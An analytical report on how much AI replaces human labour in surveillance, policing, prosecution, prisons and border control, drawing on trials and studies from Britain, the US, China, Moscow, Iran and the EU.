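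The railway trial tempers the other results in the table. It made only one false match in half a million faces, which is excellent, but it cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. At Croydon's rate, it would have led to about 180. A camera can find only people who are on its list and walk past it. In August the railway police moved some deployments to Underground stations and extended the trial to November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

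In Croydon, an arrest every 35 minutes implies about 100 hours of operation, and so about 4,700 faces scanned an hour. The software compares these faces with a watchlist of thousands, which officers could not do by hand. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* describes staff who switched on and monitored the cameras remotely while officers waited in the street to make the stops. This is supervised replacement of the lookout, but not of the officer who makes the arrest. The Metropolitan Police plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and its commissioner also wants AI to analyse ordinary CCTV footage.

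### Following a vehicle or a person

A number plate is much easier to recognise than a face, because governments design plates to be read and no two cars should have the same one. A plate reader finds the plate in a picture, converts its characters to text, compares the text with a list of wanted vehicles, and stores the time and place. Once enough cameras feed the same database, anyone with access can look up where a car was last Tuesday, even if nobody suspected its owner then. Previously, a team of officers would have had to follow the car that day.

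*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance, policing and military systems. The largest camera network it describes belongs to the American company Flock Safety, which has cameras in more than 6,000 US cities. Businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens own many of the cameras and their data, and police forces search across the network. The network also connects to national police databases, including the FBI's list of wanted people and stolen property.

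Better image recognition would do little to prevent the worst mistakes in licence plate reading. Sania and colleagues note reports that many national police databases are routinely out of date or wrong. If a driver recovers a stolen car and nobody deletes the entry, a plate reader that gets every character right will still flag the car at each camera it passes, sending officers after its owner.

Flock's users have to record why they are searching, which should let an auditor find an officer who is tracking a former partner or a political opponent. Investigators found that the reasons were often too vague to check, and the company cannot detect such abuse itself. Private owners receive no legal or ethical training. Sania and colleagues also describe private citizens and law enforcement officials sharing data informally, which lets federal agencies get around state laws on plate data. In those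 cases, an official who refuses to hand over the state's records can no longer stop the search, because someone else has the same data.

Following a person takes more work. Software can recognise the same face at one camera after another, which works best where everyone has to pass close to a lens, as at the ticket gates of the Moscow Metro. By 2022, police had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after the Sfera system identified them. Software can also match clothing, build or gait when no camera has a clear view of the face. NIST's video test excluded this kind of matching and did not score how well software keeps track of someone, so the test's low miss rates do not apply to following a person through a crowd.

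### Reading and sorting messages

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a joke about the conversation that someone sent to a colleague on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The sender could still see the message on a computer, but it disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. The same thing happened when another user tried the same phrase.

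Presumably no censor read the joke, in which case software fully replaced the censor, at least for that message. The state risked little, because wrongly deleting a joke does it almost no harm. Chinese platforms once relied on human reviewers to check posts, but by 2023 the country had 1.05 billion internet users. Law describes the tools that WeChat and the social networks Weibo and Douyin now use to scan text, photographs and video as people post them.

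The simplest filter blocks posts that contain forbidden words. Developers train a more advanced filter, a classifier, on posts that censors have removed, and it estimates how closely a new post resembles them. Both are established systems. A large language model can instead apply written instructions to a post unlike any it has seen, so it may catch criticism that contains no forbidden words.

*Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (TechCrunch, 2025) describes a leaked dataset that is the clearest public evidence that someone in China is building such a system. The dataset held 133,000 examples of content for a language model to sort, covering subjects such as rural poverty, corrupt officials, labour disputes and Taiwan. Its documentation mentioned "public opinion work", a term for monitoring and steering what people say. One example criticised the powerful indirectly, using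 an old saying about monkeys that scatter when their tree falls. The leak did not reveal who had built the system or how accurate it was.

People still do much of the work. Law writes that software makes the first pass and humans decide the ambiguous cases. The research group InterSecLab analysed leaked documents about censorship equipment that China exports. The documents describe a similar division, in which AI flags suspicious users and traffic, and analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do next. People also have to update the system when the leadership becomes sensitive about something new. For example, a model could not have predicted before the parade that the number 150 would become sensitive.

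### The Digital Dictator's Dilemma

The political scientist Eddie Yang identified a deeper obstacle in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* (2023). AI learns to recognise dissent from examples, but people who fear punishment stop writing their dissent down. The more successfully a state represses speech, the worse the data its AI learns from. Law calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and adds that people who do speak use puns, homophones and cultural references, which make forbidden posts harder to tell from innocent ones. Protesters against the pandemic lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no text to classify.

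A censor might make up for the shortage with posts from freer platforms such as X and Facebook. Law doubts that this works well, because people criticise the government differently where it can punish them. Law also reports that in academic simulations the extra data did not offset the bias. Hiring foreigners to write examples has the same problem, because few of them know the slang.

Yang was writing about systems that learn mostly from labelled examples. Language models weaken that assumption because they are trained on a large part of the world's text, including plenty of satire, and don't need thousands of censored posts to interpret a saying about monkeys. This should make the dilemma less severe for old jokes and familiar complaints, but it helps much less with a code word that friends invented yesterday or with opinions that people keep to themselves. The dilemma also matters less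 to a state that only wants to keep criticism from spreading. Self-censorship serves that goal, though it may leave the state with no idea how angry its citizens are.

Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, hopes that people can invent new forms of protest faster than AI surveillance can learn to detect them. But new forms of protest have to spread to have an effect, and once many people understand a code, the censors usually do too.

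### Joining records

A phone number in one file and a car in another become much more useful once an analyst knows that they belong to the same woman. If both files contain her identity number, joining them is a routine database operation that needs no AI. The obstacle is usually that different offices hold the files and are not allowed or not willing to share them.

In Xinjiang, western China, the government removed that obstacle. The police's Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines biometric and medical records, electricity and water use, locations and digital communications, mostly about the Uyghur minority. It also includes a database of second-hand cars. Moscow's Sfera system draws on passport records and files from public services and local administration. Officials who collected the data for one purpose need not agree to its use for another, or even be told about it.

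When files share no number or name, the analyst has to work from what people write. An anonymous account might mention a profession, a city, a dog and a dislike of a particular film director. An investigator could sometimes identify the author from such details, but it took hours for a single account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to extract such details from raw posts, search for people with similar details and reason about which was the best match. In tests on accounts whose owners the researchers already knew, the method found up to 68% of the matches with nine in ten of its answers right, while the best older method found almost none.

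Linking anonymous accounts to real people is the part of surveillance analysis that general-purpose language models have changed most, because they replace hours of skilled reading that older software could not do. The method is still some way from identifying every anonymous critic. The researchers who matched accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles had to pick people who had at some point connected the two themselves, and such people are probably less careful than a dissident in hiding. A state would also have to search among far more candidates, which makes a wrong match more likely. Even at the error rate in the test, a police force that arrested everyone the system named would arrest the wrong person one time in ten. The same error rate is very good for producing leads that an analyst then checks.

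### Predicting who will cause trouble

An officer can check on the spot whether software has correctly matched a man at a ticket gate to a photograph. Developers can also train and test the software on millions of pairs of pictures that they know show the same person or different people. But nobody can yet check a prediction that a stranger will join a riot next month. Few people in any dataset have joined a riot, and those who have did so for different reasons.

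Acting on a prediction also makes it harder to tell whether the prediction was right. If the police detain a woman because a system predicts that she will protest, nobody learns whether she would have, but the system's record will show that a threat was averted. A false alert on a London street is discovered within minutes, but a false prediction may never be, and officials who rely on the system have little reason to look for one. More capable models would not solve this problem, because it comes from how the state uses them.

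Sania and colleagues' comparison includes several attempts at prediction or something close to it. The Xinjiang platform collects data with advanced computer vision, and its indicators of suspicion have included changes in facial expression and skin pores. But according to the investigations they cite, the authorities use simple rules rather than machine-learned forecasts to decide whom to detain. Officials can report behavior such as donating to a mosque or preaching without permission. Such rules are useless for finding the few people who might commit violence, but they are enough for locking up a large part of an ethnic group.

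Lavender, an Israeli military system, recommended people in Gaza as targets based on patterns such as changing phones and addresses every few months, which people displaced by war also do. Investigative reports put its error rate at 10%. The Israeli military has said that analysts checked whether each target met the legal criteria, but the same reports describe a cursory review in which analysts spent about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. In Amsterdam, developers of a welfare-fraud system called SlimmeCheck found in testing that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than others. The city shut it down after a series of bias audits, making it the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled.

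Sania and colleagues conclude that authoritarian uses of AI do not depend on highly capable models. Their six cases support this conclusion, but they chose the cases partly because documents about them were public. The cases would therefore not include a newer, more capable system that nobody has exposed.

Moscow residents who had taken part in anti-government protests said that police arrested them before large holidays, although no protest had begun. Such arrests require only a list of past protesters and a system like Sfera to recognise their faces at the gate. Most of those people may have had no plans to protest that day, and some future protesters will not be on any list. But if a government is content to detain past protesters, it can identify them with inexpensive software that already does this well, and it does not need to predict who will protest, which no AI can do.

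## Policing, from investigation to arrest

Suppose a man robs a shop at knifepoint. An officer takes the shopkeeper's account and writes a report, and detectives look for leads and go through the evidence. Officers on patrol stop a suspect and arrest him. A prosecutor charges him, a judge sentences him and a prison holds him. AI is used at each of these stages somewhere in the world, but it does far more of the paperwork than of the arrest.

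| Stage | What AI does | How far it replaces people |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Drafts the officer's account from body-camera audio | Assistance |
| Leads | Matches faces, number plates and objects; predicts where crimes will happen | Assistance, and supervised replacement of some lookouts |
| Evidence | Transcribes and indexes footage, checks case files | Assistance |
| Patrol | Films streets from drones and robots, flags incidents | Assistance, and supervised replacement of some watching |
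| Stop and arrest | Tells officers whom to stop and where | Assistance |
| Charge | Recommends arrest or prosecution, mainly in China | Assistance |
| Sentence | Suggests sentences and drafts judgments | Assistance |
| Custody | Tracks prisoners and scores their behaviour | Supervised replacement of some watching |
| Traffic fines | Detects the offence, identifies the car, issues the fine | Full replacement where the law allows it |

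### Writing the report

A police report is often the only official record of an incident. It influences whether a court detains the suspect and what plea bargain he gets (Ferguson 2025, *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*). Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a large language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer enters basic facts such as the type of crime, fills in gaps, corrects the draft and signs it.

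Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said that colleagues using Draft One spent 82% less time on reports. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, and measured the minutes between opening and submitting each of 755 reports. They found no significant saving, and a wider analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result. The trial was designed to detect a saving of 10 minutes on reports that had previously taken about 55 minutes on average, so it could have missed a saving of a few minutes but would have detected one of 82%.

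Matthew Barter, a police lieutenant who helped run the trial, suggested a reason in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*: officers had to check and correct the drafts and still had to enter data the tool could not handle. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no time saving. Their deputy chief told reporters that the tool could not include things officers saw but didn't say, according to the digital-rights group EFF. An Open University evaluation cited in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) examined a different tool, which police in Hertfordshire, England, tried for witness statements and reports. That tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to a summary by the criminologist Ian Adams published by the ACLU, a civil-liberties group.

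Many police departments nevertheless report savings. According to KQED, officers in Fort Collins, Colorado, the department behind the 82% claim, took eight minutes per report with the tool and 23 without it, a cut of 65%. Such comparisons may overstate the savings, because officers may choose the tool for simple reports unless the department assigns it at random. Officers' impressions are also weak evidence. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams says about half of the Manchester officers who used Draft One believed it had saved them time.

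The tool might still be worth having if it wrote better reports. Adams et al. gave 92 experienced police supervisors 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of which officers had drafted with Draft One. The supervisors were not told which ones these were and could not identify them. They rated the two kinds about equal overall but the AI-assisted reports less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Twenty reports are a small sample, and accuracy was only one of several qualities rated, so this difference may not replicate. The approval rates are more troubling for anyone hoping to rely on human review, because supervisors approved about 22% of each kind even though they found the AI-assisted reports less complete.

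Checking a draft can also change what the checker remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it. Some of them got a report that contained errors. Spearing and colleagues told a conference in May that the errors distorted people's memory of the incident, and that actively reviewing the report gave only partial protection. An officer who was at the scene may be harder to mislead than someone who read a summary. But in many cases the draft can be checked only against the officer's memory, and officers may testify a year later about a report they edited rather than wrote.

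The Manchester trial used GPT-4, a model from 2023. A current model would probably produce drafts that need fewer corrections, and it could use the video as well as the sound. The officer would still have to read the draft carefully and add what the camera missed, so better writing alone is unlikely to bring the advertised savings. Axon's chief executive told investors that at least half of a police department's workload could be automated. Proof News reports that the head of a sheriff's deputies' union in Arizona, who helped defeat a $45 million AI contract there, called this absurd. Neither could cite a controlled study of police work beyond report writing.

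### Finding leads and reviewing evidence

Some police forces have used software that predicts where crimes will happen by dividing a city into small areas and ranking them by recent crimes. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), Sankin and Mattu of the news site The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a hit rate below 0.5%. The police had not patrolled the predicted locations, so deterrence does not explain the misses.

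Burglaries are rare on any one block on any one day, so a low hit rate does not prove that the software is worse than the alternative. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), Mohler and colleagues, who included founders of the same company, found that their algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. It can therefore help a commander decide where to send a car that is going on patrol anyway, but it cannot identify whom the officers should arrest.

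Chicago instead tried to predict which people were most likely to be involved in gun violence, and put them on a list. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that people on the list were neither more nor less likely than similar people to be victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The police may have used the list to find suspects.

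Software does better at identifying an object an officer already has. If the robber drops his knife, British police can photograph it and search KnifeHunter, a catalogue of 543 kinds of knife. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested KnifeHunter with a score that reaches 100% only if every picture of the right knife ranks above every picture of any other. KnifeHunter scored 85.7% on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4% on hard ones, many of which came from investigations. An analyst can compare the suggested match with the knife, so a mistake is easy to catch.

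Reviewing video evidence is a much bigger job. In a year-long trial in London, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of body-camera footage, and prosecutors and investigators were often unable to watch it. Mustafa and Husain used 27 published British recordings, totalling 118 minutes, to test whether AI could help. Each system had to transcribe the speech, identify who was speaking, and list events, such as a search or the use of a Taser, with the time of each. A second AI model judged whether the recording supported each listed event, and the researchers compared its judgments with those of people on 100 events.

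| System | Events the footage did not support | Speech attributed to the right kind of speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own system | 13.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (Alibaba) | 21.7% | 63.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (Nvidia, open-weight) | 29.5% | 52.4% |

The best system transcribed speech well, getting about one word in 18 wrong, but it attributed more than a quarter of the utterances to the wrong speaker. In a criminal case, such an error could make a bystander's threat look like the suspect's. All the systems did worst on the footage that most needs review, recordings full of shouting or crowd noise. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) similarly found that transcription worked well for routine traffic stops but deteriorated in chaotic scenes.

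The 27 recordings over-represent serious incidents because most came from news outlets, so the systems might do better on an ordinary week of police footage. Each system also ran only once. All the systems processed a minute of video in less than 39 seconds, faster than a person could watch it, so detectives could already use AI to find the moment of the search or the struggle. Mustafa and Husain recommend that a person check every output used in a record against the footage. They did not measure how long this takes, and the time saved depends on it.

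Errors in AI ratings matter less when no decision depends on a single recording. *Artificial intelligence in police research* compared AI's ratings of police encounters with those of trained observers. Several of the observers' measures were unrelated to anything the AI produced, but both methods led to the same conclusion about the programme being studied. A police chief could perhaps use AI to find out whether a training course had made officers more polite on average, but should not use it to discipline an individual officer.

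### Why traffic fines are easy to automate

Automatic traffic fines are the clearest case of full replacement in policing. In some places staff must still look at the camera's photograph before the fine goes out, but a government could drop that step without better technology.

Speeding is defined by a number that a machine can measure, so nobody has to judge what the driver intended. It is also common, and a roadside device observes it directly instead of inferring it from other behaviour, so most of the device's flags are correct. The state already knows who owns the car, and many legal systems hold the owner responsible unless he or she names another driver, so the camera doesn't have to recognise anyone. The state can collect the penalty without stopping the car and can refund it if the device was wrong, whereas it can't undo a night in a cell.

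The robbery has none of these features. Someone has to establish that the man took the money, threatened the shopkeeper, and is the person in the video, and then someone has to go and arrest him.

Officials in Shanghai want to automate penalties for a wider range of offences. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), quotes a procurement document for a high-tech district called Zhangjiang. The planned system would use cameras and drones to detect illegal parking, unlicensed street vendors and badly parked shared bicycles, and would "intelligently enforce the law" against them. It is unclear how the system would do this. Illegal parking shares nearly all the features that make speeding easy to penalise automatically. But a vendor has no number plate, and if the vendor stays put after being fined, someone has to come and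 move the cart.

### Courts and prisons in China

According to Ryan and colleagues, China has gone further than any other country in using AI to handle criminal cases after an arrest. Much of their evidence comes from state media, official announcements and tenders, which show more about what officials want than about how well the systems work. The table separates systems that appear to be in use from plans and claims.

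| Stage | In use | Planned, under development or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | Camera networks that alert officers to wanted people; more than 560 police drones in Jiujiang | Automatic penalties in Zhangjiang; DeepSeek models that analyse suspects' movements, as local police forces have announced |
| Charge | Shanghai's "206 System"; a newer system in Anhui for theft, injury, traffic-accident and dangerous-driving cases | A 50–70% cut in the time Anhui's prosecutors spend reviewing cases |
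| Judgment | Draft judgments in civil and commercial cases in Shenzhen, which a judge confirms | Extension to all kinds of case, including criminal ones |
| Prison | Real-time tracking of prisoners; face-recognition roll-calls at Panyu Prison that flag apparent anger | Predictive profiles of prisoners in Fujian; a vendor's scores for "viciousness" and difficulty of reform |

The 206 System, launched in 2019, combines data from the police, prosecutors and courts. It checks evidence, assesses whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and estimates how dangerous the suspect is. Two academics with inside access found that its assessments used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but did not disclose its data, models or accuracy.

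China's highest court said in 2022 that AI would never make rulings, and in all these systems a person formally decides. But the software can make one decision much easier than the other. Shanghai's prosecutors also use language models that recommend whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who disagrees with a recommendation to prosecute has to explain why and fill in an approval form, which goes to a superior, while one who agrees has to do neither. There were only 418 acquittals nationwide in 2024, so agreeing too often carries little risk for a prosecutor.

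This is assistance by this report's definition, since the prosecutor can still refuse. But every refusal now leaves a record, which gives a ruler who worries about disobedient officials much of what replacement would offer. Police in Xinjiang had even less freedom to refuse. Early versions of the surveillance platform there wrongly marked some people as high-risk, and officers had orders to follow it without question, so the software made the decisions that they carried out.

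Chinese state media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023. Cameras and sensors that follow every inmate can do much of a guard's watching, and software can call the roll. It is much less clear that these systems can detect a prisoner's state of mind, since someone who looks angry may not be dangerous. At Panyu prison, a psychologist responds when the system flags a prisoner as angry, but guards still have to break up any fight.

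Courts elsewhere use AI more narrowly. Two Malaysian states have used software to recommend sentences since 2020. Brazilian courts have built or adopted more than 140 programs for tasks such as finding precedents and drafting documents.

### Police drones and robots

A court can do little with a robber until someone arrests him. In 2020, a Chinese police newspaper described an arrest in Hangzhou that began with the city's "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city. The platform matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The software did the searching, but the arrest took as many officers as before.

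Drones let police search a wider area. Jiujiang's 560 drones cover 4,200 square kilometres, and the local police say the drones have made investigations more efficient. Rialto, California, has approved a package that includes drones programmed to assist first responders. A drone can reach a scene before a patrol car and show officers whether anyone is holding a weapon. An assistant police chief in Kennewick, Washington, told Proof News that people who call the police are "expecting a police officer to show up". His department had bought AI features but had not yet switched them on.

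Robots on the ground do similar work. Police forces in Massachusetts, Los Angeles, Houston and several other places have used four-legged robots, some of which can open doors, according to Tokson's essay in Lawfare. New York tried a 400-pound cone-shaped robot with cameras, sonar and 16 microphones, and about a dozen other departments use the same model. These machines let officers look into a dangerous room from outside, or keep a camera moving around a station. Tokson thinks semi-autonomous police robots are at an early stage. He describes Chinese patrol robots that come closer to making an arrest because they can follow a wanted person or fire a net, but there appears to be no documented case of a robot arresting anyone on its own.

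Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes China's current system as costly, corrupt and dependent on a lot of human effort. The Communist Party wants one that needs few people, with AI working through drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. The article's Spanish edition, *El estado de vigilancia impulsado por la IA de China* (2026), notes that police officers increasingly work in command centres and that language models are taking over some of their coordination. It also predicts that robots will move from supporting the police to detaining dissidents themselves, which would require a physical skill that no police robot is known to have.

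Most arrests begin with spoken instructions, and most people comply. Arresting someone who pulls away is harder. An officer has to grip a moving arm firmly enough to hold it without breaking it, perhaps on a wet staircase, while watching for a weapon and checking that the person can breathe. A robot would have to adjust its force many times a second as the person moved unpredictably. It would also be harder to test than a factory robot, which can practise its task thousands of times. Developers can simulate a struggle or hire actors, but they cannot test a robot on thousands of frightened people who are really trying to escape. Because a failure could kill someone, a police force that answers to courts would need the robot to be far more reliable than a number-plate reader.

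A net may stop a man from running, but somebody then has to untangle, search and handcuff him and put him in a car.

Crowds make a police robot's work harder. People block its view and push it from several directions, and stone-throwers stand among people trying to leave. A police line works partly because the crowd believes the officers will advance and can keep advancing. A few machines that people can surround or knock over do not pose the same threat unless they are armed.

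### Iran and the last mile

Iran has tested how far surveillance can replace officers on the spot. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, and it also used administrative penalties. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that police and vetted volunteers could use an app to report a car with an unveiled woman inside. The owner then received a warning by text message and could lose the car if the violations continued.

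None of this stopped women from defying the dress code or prevented the uprising of January 2026, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call the largest since 1979. The uprising spread to all 31 provinces before the regime put it down by force. The cameras may have deterred some people from defying the dress code, but nobody knows how many. But when deterrence failed, the regime's survival depended on people willing to shoot.

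*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, October 2026) argues that "seeing is not enforcing". AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. On this view, better cameras do not remove the dependence on enforcers that delayed South Korea's president so much in December 2024. They may even increase it, since a system that finds ten times as many offenders gives the police ten times as many people to arrest.

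A state doesn't have to arrest everyone it sees. *Democracy in an Age of Networked Control*, a July 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, describes modern autocracies' tools as highly integrated and able to monitor and restrict people in real time. If software can freeze a protester's bank account or stop her from boarding a train, no officer has to go near her. Others who hear about it may stay at home. Deterrence can work even where the technology doesn't reach, because people who believe they are always watched behave as if they were.

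Anastasopoulos and Lian call this belief the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. They accept that the belief makes people comply, but consider this compliance fragile. Citizens who pretend to be loyal mislead the ruler about how angry they are, and fear can quickly turn into anger once people see the system fail.

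The reply is convincing for ordinary days. Most people won't risk a small act of defiance if it would lose them their savings or their car, and a state that can rely on this needs fewer officers to enforce its rules. The reply is weaker when deterrence breaks down. Suppose 1,000,000 people in a capital would like to protest and fear keeps 99% of them at home, so the police face 10,000. If those 10,000 stay on the streets and others decide it is safe to join them, the police may face half a million by the end of the week. Software can easily freeze half a million accounts, but that does not remove the protesters from the streets, and it gives them less to lose.

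AI can reduce the force a state uses in a normal year without much reducing the force it must keep ready. A ruler who dismissed most of the police because the cameras worked well would have too few officers to send when the cameras failed.

Machines that can kill might reduce rulers' dependence on their own citizens sooner than machines that can make arrests, because shooting into a crowd requires none of the careful handling that makes restraint so hard for a robot. Iran's rulers reduced this dependence another way, by bringing in foreign militiamen, who had fewer ties to the people in the streets.

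## Border control

Border control consists of four jobs that require different capabilities from AI. Officers check people who arrive at a crossing, caseworkers decide visa applications and asylum claims, patrols watch the land between crossings, and immigration officers find and remove people who are in the country without permission. Machines already do much of the checking at crossings, because most of it is comparing faces and documents with records, but they do much less of the work of finding and removing people.

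### How an automatic gate works

A modern passport contains a chip that stores the owner's name, date of birth and photograph. Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems*, from the EU's border agency, list the checks that a gate should make. In simplified form, the gate:

1. scans the passport's printed page and uses the details on it to unlock the chip;
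2. checks the issuing country's digital signature, which reveals whether anyone has altered the data on the chip;
3. compares the printed details with those on the chip;
4. photographs the traveller and compares the face with the photograph on the chip;
5. searches watchlists and immigration records, then opens or sends the traveller to an officer.

A forger who changed the photograph on the chip would need the issuing country's secret key to sign the new data. Borrowing a genuine passport from someone who looks similar is easier, and only the fourth step can detect it. But that step compares one face with one photograph in good light, which established systems do very well.

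American airports often identify travellers by camera instead of passport, comparing each face with a small gallery of photographs of the people booked on the flight. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) already used face recognition widely for arrivals and had tried it for departures at 57 airports when a new rule let it require biometrics from all departing non-citizens, according to Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025). Biometric Update's *DHS finalizes rule expanding biometric entry exit to foreign visitors* reports that the agency now processes most international passengers this way. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that the departure system met its accuracy targets for matching faces in an early test but photographed only about 80% of passengers, partly because airline staff did not always use it.

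### The officers behind the gates

In 2023 the UK had 293 ePassport gates at 21 ports. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) describes three roles for officers at the gates, based on inspectors' observations at three airports. A roving officer watches the queue for children at risk and suspicious travellers, a monitoring officer supervises the gates on a screen, and referrals officers question the people the gates reject. At Stansted, 30 gates were open with six referrals officers and one roving officer, one fewer than the guidance recommended.

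Many of the rejections happened for reasons other than a failed face match. Gates at Luton and Stansted turned away EU citizens who had the right to live in Britain, because the Home Office had not deleted records of their earlier, unsuccessful applications. Better face recognition would not have let them through. The government's current guidance, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, also lists digital travel permissions among the common reasons for a referral.

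The roving officers sometimes noticed things the gates would have missed. One found that a passenger eligible to use the gates had a passport with missing pages. But supervision was the weaker part of supervised replacement in these airports, because officers spent much of their time managing queues, and those without radios had to shout or wave to each other across the hall.

### Europe's Entry/Exit System

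The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps with a database of the faces, fingerprints, entries and exits of non-EU citizens who visit 29 European countries for short stays. The countries began using it in October 2025 and have had to use it at every external border crossing since 10 April 2026. By late September it had registered 210 million crossings and 70,000 refusals, according to Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026). That is about one refusal per 3,000 crossings. The article describes all 210 million crossings as entries, but earlier official totals, such as the one in The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026), included exits, so the refusal rate per arrival is probably about twice as high.

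The European Commission says registering a traveller in the Entry/Exit System takes 70 seconds on average when the system works at full capacity. But on the first day of full operation, airports reported waits of two to three hours, and one flight to the UK was missing 51 passengers at departure (A4E's *Entry Exit System disruptions on first day of full operations* (2026)).

Both figures can be right, because even a short average time per traveller leads to queues when too few desks are staffed. If all 180 passengers on a plane need registering, they take up three and a half hours of desk time, or half an hour with seven desks open. If four such planes land together, the last passenger waits two hours at those seven desks.

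ACI EUROPE, the airports' trade body, blames disruption under the Schengen Entry-Exit System (EES) on outages, missing or out-of-use kiosks, automatic gates that could not process EES travellers, and too few border guards (*Review of Schengen Entry-Exit System urgently needed to avoid systemic disruptions*). In response to complaints about Portuguese airports, the Commission said that governments must provide enough guards as well as enough machines (The Portugal News, 2026). When queues become too long, some authorities switch the system off and collect no biometrics (Macdonald, 2026, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*). The travel industry still called the waits "unacceptable" in December (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*).

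The database can count the days between entry and exit, so it should be good at finding people who overstay. But if a crossing doesn't record an exit, the visitor appears never to have left. Dozens of readers contacted the British consumer magazine Which? about such problems, according to EconoTimes' *Missing EU Exit Records Can Make Schengen Stays Appear Longer* (2026).

### Why border officers refuse people

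The EU's migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, said that those 70,000 people were stopped at the border because of incorrect and false documents. The detailed figures for January to March 2026 do not support this. They come from *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* (2026) by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the database, and cover only the crossings that were using the system by then.

| Ground for refusal | Refusals | Can a record check settle it? |
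|---|---|---|
| Purpose and conditions of stay not justified | 7,202 | No |
| Already stayed three months out of six | 4,353 | Yes |
| On the shared European watchlist | 2,705 | Yes |
| No valid visa or residence permit | 2,657 | Yes |
| Not enough money for the stay | 1,401 | Rarely |
| No valid travel document | 635 | Yes |
| Considered a public threat | 473 | Sometimes |
| On a national watchlist | 342 | Yes |
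| False travel document, visa or permit | 200 | Often |
| Refused to give biometrics | 17 | Yes |

Only 1% of the refusals were for false documents. A little over half were on grounds that software could establish from accurate records, but 43% depended on the visitor's plans or money, which an officer usually has to ask about.

Britain relies even more on questioning. *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (Tuckett, 2026) reports 18,279 refusals among 59 million non-British arrivals in 2025. In 53% of the cases with a recorded reason, the officer was not satisfied that the person was a genuine visitor. Inspectors examined 100 cases and found no obviously wrong decision, but they were checking whether the records supported each decision, not whether it was correct.

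Those records would be poor training data for an AI replacement. Of 9,271 refusals in the first half of 2025, 708 had no recorded reason, and one record gave the year of an officer's first contact with a passenger as 6202. Officers also told the inspectors that managers had pressed them to admit people they wanted to question further, because queues attracted more attention than refusals. A model trained on such decisions would partly learn to base admissions on queue length.

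### Automatic lie detection

The EU funded iBorderCtrl, a research project that tried to automate the questioning of travellers. It ran from 2016 to 2019 and cost about €4.5 million. An animated border guard interviewed travellers through a webcam while software looked for signs of lying in their facial movements. In an early test on 32 people, its accuracy was about 75%. A reporter for The Intercept who tried it in 2019 answered 16 questions honestly, and the software judged four of the answers false. The system never went into regular use.

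Even if the lie detector had matched its laboratory result at the border, it would have been unusable because the people it is meant to catch are so rare. A detector that wrongly accused a quarter of honest travellers would accuse nearly 15 million of Britain's 59 million non-British arrivals, about 800 for every person officers refuse. There is also no accepted evidence that lying produces a reliable pattern of facial movements, so a more capable model might have nothing to detect.

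No better lie detector has replaced it. Instead, governments now check more travellers before they set off. Britain requires many visitors who don't need a visa to get an electronic travel authorisation (ETA), and airlines can be fined for carrying passengers who lack permission to travel. A change to someone's record can therefore keep them out of the country without a border officer meeting them, although airline staff still have to stop them boarding.

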